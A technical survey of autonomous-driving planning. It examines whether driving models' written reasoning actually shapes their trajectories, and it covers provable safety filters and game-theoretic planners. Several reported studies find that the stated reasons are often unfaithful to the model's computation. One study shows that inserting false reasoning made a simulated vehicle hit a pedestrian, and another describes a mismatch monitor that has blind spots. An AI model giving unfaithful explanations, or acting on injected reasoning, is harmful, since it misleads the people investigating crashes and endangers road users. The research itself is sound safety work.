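How much a cost map explains the planner's choice depends on how the network is connected. If the planner chooses its trajectory by adding up the costs along each candidate, the map is part of the computation, though the engineer still can't see why the network put a high cost at the merge point. If instead one branch of the network draws the map and another produces the trajectory from the same internal features, the map may be accurate but have no influence on the trajectory. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*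 (2026) describes designs that treat written reasoning in this way. An engineer can check for influence by altering the map or the predicted path and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

A counterfactual scene edit changes the planner's input instead. If the planner receives a list of nearby vehicles, the investigator deletes one and runs the planner again. If it receives camera images, software has to repaint the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models by removing objects named in their own reasoning, including 157 for Alpamayo 1.5. Shadows and reflections also had to be removed, because a red glow on the road from a missing car's tail lights would show that the car had been there. The models' new reasoning never treated the removed object as still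 present, but the new trajectory did not always carry out the manoeuvre in that reasoning.

Other models respond less to their visual input. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road* (Gangisetty, 2026) found that vision-language models often failed to adapt their driving decisions when the weather in a scene changed. Some gave confident driving recommendations even when given no image.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

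Vision-language-action models appear to offer the simplest explanation because they can write out the reasons for a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained its model on 700,000 video clips labelled with written reasons for the driver's decisions. A labeller looks at the two seconds before a decision and lists its possible causes. The labeller then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a sentence linking that action to the causes. People labelled about a tenth of the data, and other AI models labelled most of the rest.

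These sentences are therefore an observer's account of why a human driver acted. A network trained to write them learns to produce plausible reasons, which may have little to do with its own computation. The part of the network that produces the trajectory can use the images and the vehicle's recent motion directly, as well as the reasoning, so the trajectory need not depend on the text.

NVIDIA added a second stage of training to make the text and trajectory agree. Software converts each trajectory into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and extracts the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if they match in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved consistency by 37%. But a match doesn't show that the text caused the trajectory, since both could come from the same view of the road. According to Manalu and colleagues,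 the released version of Alpamayo-R1 lacks this stage, while its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, includes it.

### Testing whether the reasons affect the trajectory

Song and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes, leaving out different information each time. "Vehicle data" in the table means the ego vehicle's speed, past motion and navigation goal. The scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds of driving.

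| Available to the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| **Images, vehicle data and reasoning** | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| **Images and vehicle data** | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| **Vehicle data only** | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| **Images and reasoning** | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model given no view of the road drove as well as the others. It had apparently learned to continue its recent motion, which usually works over three seconds when the surrounding traffic replays a recording. In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the vehicle's past motion. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the correct turn, but the trajectory went the other way.

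Most of these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they show that a planner can do without reasoning, not that every planner ignores it. Manalu and colleagues worked with finished models. They kept the scene and the random seed fixed, rewrote the decision in a model's reasoning, and measured how far the trajectory moved. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the movement that a harmless paraphrase caused. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked how often the unedited trajectory ended on the side that the reasoning had named:

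| | Average shift after a rewritten decision | Share of the camera-blanking effect | Left or right matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpamayo 1.5** | 0.64 m | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| **Alpamayo-R1** | 0.48 m | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| **AutoVLA** | 0.26 m | 10% | 66 of 74 |

The trajectories of AutoVLA, another driving model, usually matched the decision stated in its reasoning text, but rewriting that decision had little effect on them. Deleting the text moved the trajectory more than twice as far as rewriting the decision did. Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its actions is therefore poor evidence that the reasons influenced the actions.

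In the CARLA simulator, the stated intentions of a model called ORION closely matched its changes of speed. But Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *VLADriveBench* that the model's reasoning text affected its planned trajectory regardless of what the text meant. Inserting a passage of reasoning that had once accompanied braking shortened the trajectory by an average of 0.44 metres, and inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

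Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted reasoning. On an empty street, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted reasoning about a car in the way, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. They also placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the claim that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it always stopped without the inserted claim. When a stopped car filled the lane, the same claim had no effect.

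These results look stronger than the 19% in the table, probably because Alpamayo was trained on real images and CARLA's look different. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. The pedestrian trials also show that when a model's reasoning is faithful, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. A model whose driving doesn't depend on its text avoids this danger, but its explanations are useless to an investigator.

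### Matching words to a curved road

The poor left-right results for Alpamayo call for some caution because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the trajectory ended relative to the vehicle's starting position. If a car nudges left within its lane while the road bends right, it may end up to the right of where it started, which counts as a mismatch.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this by judging 150 Alpamayo 1.5 outputs by hand. They first checked whether each stated reason was true of the scene, safe and logical. A third failed, mostly because the text described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. Reasons for keeping to a lane passed in 61 of 75 cases. The kinds of reasons a merge depends on failed most often, with only 16 of 42 passing for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

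The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 sound reasons. Seven of the 26 trajectories that didn't match their reasons were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, even when its cause is unknown. Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor to catch mismatches, and it became more accurate when they gave it the trajectory's position relative to the lane. It still raised many false alarms, and it can't catch an unsafe trajectory that matches its reason.

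Changes in the stated reason may serve as a warning too. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs in 15,968 samples. The trajectory moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reason changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. The disturbance could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the new reason changed the trajectory.

### Useful reasons and faithful ones

Writing reasons can improve driving without explaining it. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning*, varied how strongly the reasoning steered Alpamayo 1.5. At each step of refining the trajectory, they computed one update with the reasoning and one without it, and combined them as

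update = without + w × (with − without).

A weight of w = 0 removes the reasoning, and w = 1 leaves the model unchanged. The model passed 243 of 300 simulated scenes at w = 0, 252 at w = 1, and 262 when a small controller chose w at every step. Reasoning seems to help, and it helps more when its weight can be reduced. But each scene ran only once per setting, so chance could explain some of the nine-scene difference between w = 0 and w = 1.

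Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, call reasoning functional if it improves driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 pairs of outputs from the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for reasoning that fits the scene, follows from one step to the next and matches the action. This model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model to rare, artificially edited scenes. The researchers also prove that any fully faithful model would pass such consistency checks, but a model can pass them all while computing its trajectory in a way its reasoning doesn't reflect.

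A plausible reason may be enough for a passenger. "Waiting for the car on the left" is reassuring and useful if the vehicle is in fact waiting for a car on the left. An investigator who relies on the same explanation could blame the wrong component. Questioning the model afterwards is unlikely to help. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models questions such as whether the vehicle would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The models' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of their trajectories.

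### Testing behaviour instead

An engineer could reply that this inspection is unnecessary because safety depends on what the vehicle does. An opaque planner that has safely completed millions of varied merges may deserve more trust than a transparent one with a wrong driver model, which can still crash. Regulators license human drivers without examining their brains, and people's accounts of their own driving are unreliable too.

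This is a good argument for an assessor, but it takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a planner fails in fewer than one merge in 1,000, an assessor needs about 3,000 merges in a row without a failure. The result applies only to merges like those in the test, and retraining the network means repeating the tests. Scores can also hide a basic fault, as they did for the model that drove without seeing the road. Waymo argues publicly against relying on a single black box.

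Behavioural tests are more informative when they change one thing at a time. Replacing the images with those from a contradictory scene barely changed the scores of Song and colleagues' model, which exposed the problem without interpreting the model's weights. After a crash, an investigator can similarly rerun the planner without the other car, or with that car delayed by half a second. Such a test identifies which input mattered, but not what an engineer should change in the network.

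## Setting safety limits that can be proved

Testing can support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 merges, but fatal crashes are far rarer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate for human drivers at about one death per million hours of driving. Showing by testing alone that an automated vehicle is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those no one has encountered while driving.

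A safety guarantee consists of a property, a list of assumptions, and a proof that the property holds whenever the assumptions do. On the ramp, the property might be that the ego vehicle never hits the car it merges behind. The assumptions might be that this car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, that the ego vehicle can brake at 4 or more, and that its sensors measure the gap correctly. The proof is a calculation of stopping distances. If the car in front brakes at 10, the proof is still correct but no longer rules out a collision.

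No planner can guarantee that the ego vehicle will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it. A car can be sure of avoiding that position only by staying off the road. Safety proofs therefore cover weaker properties, such as that the ego vehicle won't cause a crash, or that it will avoid one as long as other drivers stay within stated limits.

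### Why a Nash equilibrium is not a guarantee

Some game solvers, including ALGAMES, forbid the cars to overlap, but this doesn't guarantee safety even when the solver converges, which it sometimes fails to do. The constraint applies to both drivers' plans, so the solver satisfies it partly by choosing what the human will do, and the real driver may do something else.

Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 18 metres a second, 6 metres ahead of a human driving at 20. In the equilibrium, the human brakes at 1 metre per second squared for two seconds, and the gap settles at 4 metres. If the real human doesn't brake, the gap closes in three seconds. The ego vehicle will replan about thirty times before then and can probably accelerate away, but the Nash condition doesn't require an escape manoeuvre to exist. A five-second plan can also satisfy every limit up to its last step and still leave the vehicle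 a metre behind a stationary lorry, moving too fast to stop.

Planners that only penalize collisions guarantee even less. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues point out in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) that such a planner's model of the human may leave out dangerous but unlikely actions. In the game that Khakpour and colleagues calibrated, cars collided in tight conflicts because the penalty for contact had an upper limit.

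### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, doesn't model what the other driver wants. It only limits what he or she might do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its simplest rule is not to hit someone from behind, which requires a minimum distance of

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

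or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a throughout that time and then brakes at only b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f from the start.

Take both cars at 20 metres a second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 behind and 8 in front:

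- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres a second.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the engineer changes only the rear car's assumed braking, from 4 to 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe distance to about 24. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance, a lane would carry about 1,500 cars an hour under the first assumption and 2,500 under the second.

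The assumption about how hard the front car can brake matters just as much. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 fewer metres. A rear car that kept 43 metres away, reacted as slowly and braked as gently as the rule allows would hit it at about 6 metres a second. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover this case, but the safe distance would rise to 68 metres, the same as behind a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other.

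The proof works by induction. While the distance is safe, the ego vehicle can drive without restriction. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the vehicle has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so a vehicle that starts at a safe distance never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of the proof for motion along the lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

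RSS takes almost no computation. It calculates an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each nearby car and applies the lowest. This makes the vehicle cautious, especially in dense traffic. At 5 metres a second, the formula with the original values gives a safe distance of 6.6 metres, whereas gaps in a dense merge can be under 2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn against an over-cautious reading of the duty of care, in which the ego vehicle may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust.

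### Reachable sets and a fallback stop

A forward reachable set contains every place another vehicle could be at a given time. Suppose the human on the main carriageway is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The human's possible positions cover 5.5 metres of road after one second, 22 metres after two seconds and 79 metres after four. A planner that had to keep its whole trajectory out of this set would rarely merge. Leung and colleagues consider the approach practical only over short horizons.

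Planners can avoid much of this caution by applying the test to an emergency plan instead of the intended one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that searches in each cycle for a trajectory that makes progress and still leaves a safe fallback for the next cycle. If it can't find one, it carries out the verified fallback it stored in the previous cycle. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) gives the two assumptions behind this safety argument: the vehicle starts in a safe state, and the reachable sets are either exact or overestimated.

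On the ramp, the fallback could be a stop before the lane ends. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes 50 metres, so the ego vehicle can keep its speed for the first 70 of the 120 metres while it looks for a gap. After that, it must brake unless it has a verified way into the main lane. Harder braking would let it decide later and use the fallback less often, but each stop would be more violent.

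The fallback must end in a safe state, and a stationary car in a motorway lane may not be safe. In *SanDRA* (2025), the fallback can instead end with a provably correct adaptive cruise controller in charge, which keeps a safe distance from then on. *SanDRA* also limits other vehicles' reachable sets to legal behaviour. This makes the sets much smaller, but the proof then doesn't cover a driver who breaks the rules.

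### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A forward set ignores the ego vehicle's ability to see what the human is doing and respond. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability allows for it by treating the encounter as a game in which the human is trying to cause a crash. For every combination of the two cars' relative position, heading and speeds, it computes

V is the smallest distance the cars reach if the ego vehicle does its best to stay clear and the human driver tries to hit it as best they can.

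If V is above zero, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the human does. Otherwise, the human could force one. The engineer does not have to estimate the human's objectives or driving style, because the worst case covers them all. The method only needs limits on how hard the human can brake, accelerate and steer.

The software computes V by dynamic programming on a grid, working backwards from collisions. Leung and colleagues described two cars with seven numbers and used a coarse grid of about 10 million cells. The computation took 70 hours on an eight-core processor. Halving the grid spacing in every dimension would multiply the number of cells by 128 and increase the time to about a year. On the road, the vehicle only has to look up the stored values.

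Leung and colleagues tested their table on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a car alongside at about 8 metres a second. The second car was virtual, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes straight into the real car's path. The real car followed its planned trajectory until V fell to a small threshold, after which the controller allowed only commands that would keep V from falling further. This was nearly as safe as switching to the full escape manoeuvre, and the car swerved much less.

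Even so, V dropped below zero for a time with both controllers, which the theory rules out. Leung and colleagues blame differences between the real car and their model of it. In some faster trials, the car also swerved completely out of its lane. The proof did not rule this out because it covered only the other car, so Leung and colleagues added a separate constraint for the edge of the road.

Adding constraints one at a time may not keep the ego vehicle safe from several human drivers at once. A table for two cars proves that it can escape from either of two humans separately, but the escape from one may lead it into the other. RSS's following rule avoids this problem because braking hard enough for the car ahead that requires the most braking is also enough for the rest.

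A neural network can approximate V much faster than a grid can, but *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) notes that such models lose the safety guarantee. The paper restores a probabilistic guarantee by certifying the learned safe sets.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the vehicle is from breaking a limit, for example by the distance to the nearest car. The vehicle may approach the limit only gradually. In steps of a tenth of a second, the rule is

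h(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now), where λ is between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.2, a margin of 10 metres can shrink to 8 in one step and to 6.4 in the next, but it can never fall below zero. At each step, a small optimisation finds the command that obeys the rule and is closest to the planner's.

However, the vehicle may be unable to follow the rule. At 20 metres a second, the ego vehicle covers 2 metres per step. As it approaches a stationary car, the rule still allows a step at full speed when the margin is 10 metres, but in the following step the margin may shrink by only 1.6 metres. The vehicle would have to slow to 16 metres a second within a tenth of a second. That requires braking at 40 metres per second squared, which no car can do, so the guarantee no longer holds.

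Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) fix this in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by redefining h as the smallest clearance that would occur if every vehicle began braking now and continued along its route until it stopped. If h is positive, braking is always a permitted command, so the optimisation always has a solution, a property called recursive feasibility.

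Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on ten deliberately unsafe learned policies driving up to 16 vehicles through a simulated roundabout and intersection. Without a filter, the policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. With filters that planned one step ahead, they had between 0.25 and 1.22, and every collision followed a step in which the optimisation had no solution. All the filters that planned for a full stop prevented every collision. The new filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step, and the number of vehicles reaching their exits rose by more than a third because crashes no longer removed them.

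But the proof assumes that all the vehicles are automated, run the filter, and share their positions and routes without delay. Like the Nash equilibrium's collision constraint, it relies on the other driver to help avoid a crash. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of a German roundabout with automated ones. The median journey was 14% shorter and there were no crashes. The policies entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 1.4 seconds away, whereas the recorded humans did so half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away. The filter has no rule about right of way, and a human on the roundabout might not brake for a car that pulled out so late.

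### Putting a safety filter around a network

All of these methods can protect a learned planner even if no one understands its weights. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that measures the risk of the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that controls when and how the fallback is applied. The filter may replace the network's action completely or change it to the nearest safe action.

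*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Hamilton-Jacobi table to steer a diffusion planner away from dangerous trajectories as the planner refines them, and then to correct the final command. This planner computes its refinements from a cost function instead of learning them, but the same filter would work on a trained network. In 100 simulated U-turns at quarter scale, the oncoming drivers yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated to block it.

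Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, use a much simpler check. They assume every other vehicle will hold its velocity, and reject any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. The candidate trajectories come from a learned planner and a rule-based one, and if both fail, the vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests another filter on a learned controller for several cars at an intersection.

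| | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with it | Cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Barrier function with full stop** | 1.39 per km | 0 | changed 13.7% of actions |
| **Reachability table, U-turn** | 10 in 100 trials | 0 | 4.7 s per turn instead of 4.3 |
| **Two-second check, nuPlan** | 40 in 1,118 scenes | 16 | emergency braking in 0.12% of steps |
| **Sampling-based filter, five cars** | 15 in 100 cases | 0 | some needless interventions |

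These are large reductions, and they came with surprisingly little loss of progress. But zero collisions in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, so the stronger claims depend on the proofs, which hold only under certain conditions. DualShield's table assumes that human drivers can turn by at most 10 degrees a second, while the ego vehicle can turn by 60. The filter can also break its own safety constraint, at a very high penalty, so that its optimisation always has a solution. Each step took 0.78 seconds to compute, nearly eight planning cycles. The two-second check has no proof, because a driver departs from the forecast as soon as they brake or turn.

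Collision counts are misleading if the vehicle hardly moves. One planner that Yang and colleagues used for comparison never crashed but also never completed a U-turn. Another never crashed but completed only 80% of the turns and took 7.4 seconds over them. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a system's collision rate together with how often it uses its fallback. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, two filters had no collisions, but the one that replaced unsafe actions outright used the fallback in 66 of every 1,000 vehicle-steps, while the one that adjusted them used it in 3.

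A filter can also cause distribution shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of robots, explains that each correction can push the system towards states that were rare in its training data. A driving policy that never braked halfway through a merge during training may handle the rest of the merge badly. To address this, Xu and colleagues trained their policies further with the filter running and a penalty for each intervention. The share of actions the filter changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. With the filter switched off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.89 before the extra training.

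A conventional barrier filter makes the smallest correction it can at each moment, even if that means larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a network to estimate those later corrections. Using the estimates halved the average intervention effort in 100 collision-avoidance tests. The network affects only the choice among commands that the barrier already permits, so errors in its estimates can't remove the safety guarantee.

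### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification tries to prove a property of the network itself, without a filter. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines the task as showing that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a permitted set A. For example, X might contain every situation with a gap under 20 metres and a closing speed above 5 metres per second, and A might contain every command that brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more.

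Many neural networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed pattern of which units output zero, the whole network is a linear formula that software can check exactly, but 50 units have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. Verification tools rule out many patterns at once, yet their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of units, so the method suits a small controller far better than a policy with six million weights.

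Even stating the property to be proved is hard when the input is a camera image, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car approaching on the main carriageway. Engineers often prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to one image can't change the output much. The proof doesn't cover other images, and the output for the original image may still be wrong.

A proof about single outputs must also be combined with a model of how the vehicle and the traffic move. KeYmaera X, the prover used for the RSS proof, can do this, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies it to a neural car controller.

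Safety filters that contain neural networks need verification as much as planners do. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned barrier function meant to override unsafe commands, and only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a statistical guarantee for a network of any size. To put a margin around forecasts of the human's position, an engineer would:

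1. Collect n recorded merges that played no part in training.
2. Measure how far each driver strayed from the network's forecast.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

With 99 merges and δ = 5%, this is the 95th-smallest error. If that error is 3 metres, the next driver has at least a 95% chance of staying within 3 metres of the forecast. This is true however poor the network is, because a worse network produces a larger margin. But one failure in 20 is a lot for a margin meant to prevent crashes, and reducing the rate to one in a million would take 999,999 recorded merges.

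The guarantee requires the new merge to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, as if it had been picked at random from all of them together. Successive plans from one drive don't meet this condition, because they share the same driver, road and weather. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) certifies a minimum clearance for the chosen trajectory. It calibrates on whole drive sessions, so the sixty plans the ego vehicle makes on the ramp don't count as sixty separate samples.

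A deeper problem is that other drivers react to the ego vehicle. If an engineer records their behavior while the vehicle hangs back, then uses the resulting margin to plan bolder merges, the recorded prediction errors no longer apply. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes an adaptive method that updates the margin as new data arrive, but the method's guarantee covers only the average over a very long run. A vehicle that is safe on open road could meet a 95% average while failing in most of its merges.

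*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proposes updating the planner in stages and using a form of conformal prediction that tolerates a shift in people's behaviour. This approach is promising, but the guarantee still depends on people reacting to each update no more strongly than the method allows.

### What a filter cannot prevent

A filter that uses the same detections as the planner can't avoid a car that the perception software has missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) simulated this by hiding an obstacle in the lane from a learned driving system, which hit it in every run. A separate safety layer that could still detect the obstacle braked in time, but in one version the car then stayed where it was. *AutoAgent0* (2026) similarly gives its checker an independent detection module that compares camera and lidar data. It prevented many collisions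 in simulation, but some of the rescued drives ended in a permanent stop because the system found no acceptable way to continue.

Some conflicts are already unavoidable when the filter first detects them. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions that remained after their two-second check. In five, the scene began with the ego vehicle in a collision or about to have one. Another five involved objects that flickered or didn't exist. Four came from perception noise and the limits of the constant-velocity forecast, and in the last two the benchmark had assigned fault to the wrong vehicle. A different filter would not have helped in the first five, though on a real road an earlier decision might have kept the vehicle out of that position.

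The intervention can also do harm. Suppose the filter responds to a false detection by braking fully from 20 metres a second. A human driver following at the same speed who takes 1.31 seconds to respond, the median delay that Khakpour and colleagues found, travels 26 metres before touching the brake. If the human follows more closely than that and brakes no harder than the ego vehicle, the cars collide. Under RSS the driver behind is responsible and the ego vehicle's guarantee holds, but the people in both cars may be hurt. Gentler interventions cause discomfort. In the roundabout experiment, the filtered vehicles' jerk, or rate of change of acceleration, was about four times that of the human drivers.

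### What is lost when a network replaces the game

Unlike a network's trajectory, a converged game solution lets an engineer confirm that the plan keeps all the modelled cars apart at every step and see how it assumes the human will drive. If the merge works only because the human brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the solution includes that braking. A network's trajectory may depend on the same cooperation without showing it.

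A filter can recover the first of these by comparing the network's trajectory with a separate forecast, as Le Large and colleagues do, but it can't recover the second. The filter can't tell whether the trajectory depends on the human braking, so it has to make its own assumption. If it assumes the worst case, it will block merges that would have gone well, and if it assumes everyone holds their speed, it may approve one that fails when the human accelerates.

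A game-theoretic planner doesn't guarantee protection from a human driver who ignores the equilibrium, so it needs a safety filter as much as a learned planner does. The filter designed by Xu and colleagues accepts commands from either. An engineer who replaces the game with a neural network and keeps the same filter also keeps the guarantee, provided that the proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its commands. Conformal margins do depend on the planner, because they are calculated from drivers' reactions to it, so the engineer would have to collect new recordings before relying on them again.

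## Combining game solving with learned models

A hybrid planner keeps an explicit game but uses learned components for the parts that are slow to compute or hard to specify by hand. A network can supply the solver's initial guess, the human driver's cost function, the human's response to each possible plan, or a short list of likely trajectories. The choice of component determines which computation the planner avoids and which property it loses.

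### Learned first guesses

Newton-type solvers depend on a good first guess, which doesn't have to come from a network. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (2026) uses a warm start and runs only a few iterations per planning cycle. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) takes the first guess from traffic rules, so on the ramp the solver would start by assuming the main-lane car goes first.

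A network helps more when the planner also has to infer the other drivers' goals. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) presents a planner that estimates each driver's desired speed and target lane. It solves the game, compares the solution with the last second of observed motion, adjusts its estimates and repeats, up to 30 times. In a simulated ramp merge, this took 0.081 seconds with three cars, 0.29 with five and 0.68 with seven. When a small network supplied the initial estimates, the seven-car time fell by more than 60%, with only a slight loss in performance. A 60% reduction would still leave 0.27 seconds, nearly three planning cycles.

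The planner without the network had no collisions in 100 five-car merges, while a predict-then-plan controller had 44. The other cars were also solving a game of the same form, which favours a planner built on that assumption.

Using a learned model for the solver's first guess has very little downside, because the solver still works on the same equations and a bad guess mostly makes it slower. But a network trained on traffic in which main-lane drivers usually make room might lead the solver to the equilibrium in which the human yields.

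### Learned costs

To train that network, Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora needed a differentiable game solver, which computes both a solution and how the solution would change if the costs changed slightly. Write z for the solution and θ for the unknown numbers in the drivers' costs. For the limits that are active at the solution, the conditions form a system of equations F(z, θ) = 0, and

∂z/∂θ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

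Computing the derivative requires solving one extra set of linear equations. Suppose the derivative shows that a desired speed 1 metre a second higher would put the human driver 1.5 metres further along the road after two seconds. If the real car is 3 metres further along than predicted, the estimate of desired speed is about 2 metres a second too low. Training uses the same correction to adjust the weights of the network that made the estimate.

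The derivative avoids much of the trial and error in Khakpour and colleagues' method. But it describes only small changes around one equilibrium, so it can't show that a different θ would make the drivers swap places.

An engineer can still read a learned cost if its parts have names, such as desired speed. A single learned number for driving style is harder to interpret. Chen, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction*, trained a network on recorded traffic at intersections without signals. The network proposes each driver's motion and a style weight w_i, and an optimiser then improves one driver's plan at a time. The game is a potential game with a shared function Φ, except that a change of plan by driver i changes that driver's cost by

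w_i × (change in Φ).

Chen and colleagues interpret a large weight as a cautious driver and a small one as an aggressive driver. However, the weight multiplies all of a driver's costs by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. Drivers with weights of 0.5 and 2 have the same best response, and the weight can affect the result only if the optimiser stops early. The paper's proof of convergence to a Nash equilibrium assumes that the optimiser finds the exact minimum at every step, which is hard to ensure because the penalty for coming too close is non-convex.

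### Learned responses and learned equilibria

A planner can also use a learned model of the human driver's response instead of solving for it. In *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) trained a network to predict how a second car would respond to any trajectory the ego vehicle might choose. The planner then looks for a pair of trajectories in which the second car's matches the network's prediction and the ego vehicle's is optimal with the second car's held fixed.

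Holding the other trajectory fixed is what makes the result a Nash equilibrium. In the paper's one-step example, the conditions are

4v₁ − 2v₂ = 2 and v₂ = (v₁ − 1)/2,

where v₁ is the ego vehicle's velocity and v₂ the other car's. The solution is v₁ = 1/3 and v₂ = −1/3. If the planner instead substituted the response into its own cost before minimising, it would choose v₁ = 0.4. That is the Stackelberg solution, with the ego vehicle as leader.

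Rabbani and colleagues tested the method from 1,200 starting positions in a two-car race, planning half a second ahead. DGSQP is a Newton-type game solver:

| | Games solved | Median time | Slowest 5% took over | Solutions that came too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned response** | 70.0% | 0.84 s | 2.2 s | 7.1% |
| **Iterative best response** | 88.4% | 0.24 s | 0.84 s | 8.4% |
| **DGSQP** | 62.0% | 0.70 s | 7.3 s | 0.8% |

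The learned response was slower than iterative best response and solved fewer games. Most failures occurred because the solver found no plan that satisfied both the network's prediction and the other limits. With the learned response, the planner doesn't need the other driver's cost function, which both alternatives received in full, but the solution is an equilibrium only to the extent that the network is accurate.

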